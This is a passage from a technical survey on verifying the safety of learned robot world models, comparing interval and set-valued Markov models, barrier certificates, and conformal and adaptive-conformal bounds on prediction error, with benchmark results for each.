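The meshes used for walking robots can add escapes or hide them. An interval Markov model avoids this by giving each transition probability a range wide enough to cover every state in a region. The calculation then uses the worst values in these ranges to produce a guaranteed bound.

To find the ranges, one divides the possible noise values into pieces with known probabilities. For a starting region and one piece of noise, the reachable set contains every possible next state. The lower limit for a target region is the total probability of the pieces whose reachable set lies entirely inside the target. The upper limit is the total probability of the pieces whose reachable set intersects the target.

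These ranges discard useful information. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example with five equally likely pieces of noise, one of which always leads to region 5 or region 6. Neither region is certain to receive the state, so the lower limit on each region's probability is zero. The interval model therefore allows both probabilities to be zero at once, although they must add up to at least one fifth.

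Their remedy is a set-valued model. Each piece of noise $c$ keeps its exact probability $P(c)$ and leads to a set of regions $Q_c$, from which the calculation picks the worst member. If $p_n(r)$ is the guaranteed probability of staying safe for $n$ steps from region $r$, then

$$p_{n+1}(r)=\sum_c P(c)\,\min_{r'\in Q_c}p_n(r') .$$

Gracia and Lahijanian prove that this bound is never worse than the interval model's for the same regions and pieces of noise. They tested both on a heating controller that must keep several rooms within a temperature range for 15 steps. The system is a standard benchmark with known equations, so the test avoids the added difficulty of enclosing a neural network.

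| Rooms | Regions | Interval model, certified safety | Set-valued model, certified safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 145 | 0.974 | 0.989 |
| 3 | 1,729 | 0.928 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 20,737 | 0.857 | 0.975 |

Simulations gave a safety probability of 1.000 in all these cases. For four rooms, the certified risk of 2.5% is thus at least 50 times the simulated risk. The set-valued model took about seven minutes to build and solve, against about two for the interval model, and needed almost three times the memory. The improvement in the certified probability can be much larger when the noise is strong. For a simulated vehicle with three state variables, the average certified probability of reaching a goal safely rose from 0.05 to 0.41 with 37 pieces of noise. With 101 pieces, it rose from 0.48 to 0.71, while simulations gave about 0.9.

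A rough calculation for the clipped unit shows why these bounds are loose for rare events. The worst choice within each set always moves the state toward the boundary. If the regions and the pieces of noise are both 0.1 wide, this shifts the state toward the boundary by about 0.1 per step on average. Over a whole escape, the effect is equivalent to starting 0.3 closer to the boundary, and the certified escape rate is about 750 times the true one. A width of 0.02 reduces this factor to about 4.5, and a width of 0.002 to about 1.2. A computer can easily handle a thousand regions on a line, but the four-room model has only 12 per variable, and halving their width would multiply the total number of regions by 16.

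A barrier function is therefore better suited than a grid to a small system with a well-estimated committor. Neither method can handle a system close to the size of an RSSM.

### What a bound on the model proves about the world

A certificate for a learned model says nothing by itself about the real system. Suppose that, at every state, the one-step distributions of the model and the real system differ by at most $\delta$ in total variation. Then one can simulate the two side by side with shared random numbers so that, at each step, they separate with a probability of at most $\delta$. Over $T$ steps they separate with a probability of at most $T\delta$, so

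$$\big|P_{\rm world}-P_{\rm model}\big|\le T\delta .$$

This is the condition that Goodall and Belardinelli used for their shield. For the clipped unit, certifying a risk of $5\times10^{-6}$ over 15 steps to within half that value requires $\delta\approx1.7\times10^{-7}$. Confirming this by experiment would be infeasible for most systems, because it would take about 18 million repetitions at just one state to rule out an unseen outcome of probability $\delta$ with 95% confidence.

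In the same example, the condition is much stricter than necessary. If the only error is in the noise level $\sigma$, a total variation of $1.7\times10^{-7}$ corresponds to learning $\sigma$ to within one part in three million. But the escape rate changes by at most half as long as $\sigma$ is accurate to about 1.6%. The condition is too strict because total variation counts every discrepancy, including slight errors in the spread around the attractor, which rarely cause accidents.

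A better approach is to prove the barrier condition for every system the real one could be. Suppose we know that the real unit has a slope of at least 1.45 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of at most 0.155. The function $2\Phi(-6.77x)$ satisfies the barrier condition for all such units, with growth of at most $3.0\times10^{-6}$ per step, which keeps the risk below $4.5\times10^{-5}$ over 15 steps. The total-variation argument would have to add at least 24 percentage points to the model's risk to cover the same uncertainty in $\sigma$ alone. The certificate still assumes Gaussian noise, and Laplace noise would invalidate it.

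Interval Markov models can also include this kind of uncertainty, with ranges estimated from data. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, do this for camera-based systems. They assume that the dynamics and the controller are known, but that the vision network's estimates of the state have random errors. For each region of the state space, they count how often each size of error occurs and compute a confidence interval for its probability. A model checker then finds the worst case. With confidence $1-\alpha$ in the data, the probability of a safe trajectory is at least $1-\beta$.

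For rare jumps, the errors missing from the data matter most. As written, the procedure computes intervals only for errors in the data, so any other error would need a separate upper limit on its probability. With 10,000 observations of a region, 11 possible error sizes and 95% confidence, that limit would be about 0.06%. If such an error could cause an accident, the risk over 15 steps could be almost 1%.

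Peper and colleagues also test whether a guarantee still applies in a new environment, such as different lighting. They collect new data, calculate a range of plausible error probabilities for each region and find the chance that these probabilities lie within the original intervals. They recommend summarising the regions by the median of these chances, because regions with little new data would otherwise dominate. The median reliably shows a general change in the environment, but it can fail to show a change that affects fewer than half of the regions. The states near a basin boundary are usually among the least visited, so a system could pass this test and still have a very different escape rate.

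### Conformal bounds on latent prediction errors

In a latent world model, even the true state is unavailable, so the learned equation can't be compared with a known one. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (*Pixels to Proofs*, 2026) instead use conformal prediction, which turns a sample of past errors into a limit for future ones. They encode held-out images, let the model predict each next latent state, and record the error $e_i$. A second network estimates the typical size and shape of the errors as a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which is used to give each error a score $r_i=e_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}e_i$.

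For a plan of $T$ steps with an allowed failure probability $\delta$ (now a tolerance that the user chooses), they sort the $n$ scores and take the one at position

$$\big\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta/T)\big\rceil$$

as the limit. A new error drawn in the same way exceeds it with a probability of at most $\delta/T$. Adding up the steps gives a probability of at most $\delta$ that any error in the plan exceeds the limit. No assumption about the shape of the error distribution is necessary.

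The planner then treats the errors as bounded disturbances. It chooses a path and a feedback rule together, computes a tube containing every latent state that the allowed errors could produce, and keeps the whole tube inside the region that a learned classifier labels safe. The classifier has its own conformal safety margin. The tube must also stay within a region that contains most of the held-out latent states, so the planner doesn't rely on predictions far from the data.

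Nath and colleagues tested the method, called SLS², on three simulated tasks with safety constraints, using 35 random start and goal pairs for each. The latent states had 10 or 24 components, several times more than in the systems certified with barrier functions. The method can handle this many because it analyses only the surroundings of one planned path.

| Task | SLS², safe runs | Same planner without tubes, safe runs | Learned safety filter, safe runs |
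|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moving a cube | 94% | 31% | 0% |
| Moving a rope with two arms | 100% | 69% | 37% |

The comparison without tubes keeps the planned path near the training data but ignores prediction errors. Adding tubes clearly improved safety in the cube and rope tasks, but it made SLS² more cautious in the rope task, where it reached the goal in 89% of runs, compared with 92% without tubes. Even with 35 safe runs out of 35, the failure rate could be as high as 8% at the 95% confidence level.

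The guarantee also depends on assumptions that the experiments do not test. The errors must be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning they behave like further draws from the same collection, but a planner chooses its own path and may favour states where the errors are different. The tubes are calculated from a linear approximation of the learned dynamics, and the proof does not add the error of that approximation to the disturbances. The theorem also covers only one plan of $T$ steps, while the robot replans after every action.

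Conformal limits also require a lot of data for very small risks. If the position in the sorted list exceeds $n$, the limit is infinite, so the method needs at least about $T/\delta$ held-out transitions. Over 15 steps, 300 are enough for a 5% failure probability, but a failure probability of $5\times10^{-6}$ requires 3 million. Consecutive frames of the same recording would not count as independent evidence.

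### Correcting the safety estimate online

Cao and Bansal adjust to prediction errors as they appear instead of bounding them in advance. Their safety filter uses a learned value $V(z)$, which estimates the worst safety margin the robot will encounter from latent state $z$ if it acts as safely as possible. Because the world model's prediction may be wrong, the filter finds the lowest value of $V$ in a ball around the predicted next state. If that value falls below a threshold, a safety policy takes over.

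The radius of the ball comes from adaptive conformal inference. The filter sets it to a high quantile of the recent distances between predicted and encoder-inferred latent states, using a miss rate $\alpha_t$ that it updates by

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

The term $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the last distance exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, and $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment. Each miss therefore enlarges the ball, and each success shrinks it slightly. A maximum radius, calibrated on earlier trajectories, stops the search from reaching latent states that don't correspond to anything real.

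Their theorem limits how often the error exceeds the radius. With the settings of their simulated robot arm, there is a 95% probability that this happens in at most a fraction $0.3+17/T$ of the steps in a run of $T$ steps. This limit is 47% for 100 steps. For fewer than 25 steps it is above 100%, so the error could exceed the radius at every step. Even a small fraction would not bound the probability of an accident, since exceeding the radius once at the wrong moment can be enough to cause one. Cao and Bansal state that their method provides no formal safety guarantee.

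The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. In simulation, the arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the trained model had only its ordinary errors, the adaptive filter had the fewest failures of the methods tested. When Cao and Bansal introduced larger errors, by delaying the images or changing the model's time step, a filter that treats unfamiliar states as unsafe had fewer failures than the adaptive filter but often stalled before finishing the task. The adaptive filter completed the task most often.

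Another 480 trials used a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying recorded actions and letting each filter intervene. When the images arrived ten frames late, about two thirds of a second, the best competing filter rescued half as many of the failing runs as the proposed filter. Replayed actions don't respond to the filter's interventions, so these trials show whether a filter acts in time but not how well the robot would recover and continue. The theorem also assumes that new trajectories resemble the calibration data, and if those data contain no recoveries, this assumption may fail as soon as the filter intervenes.
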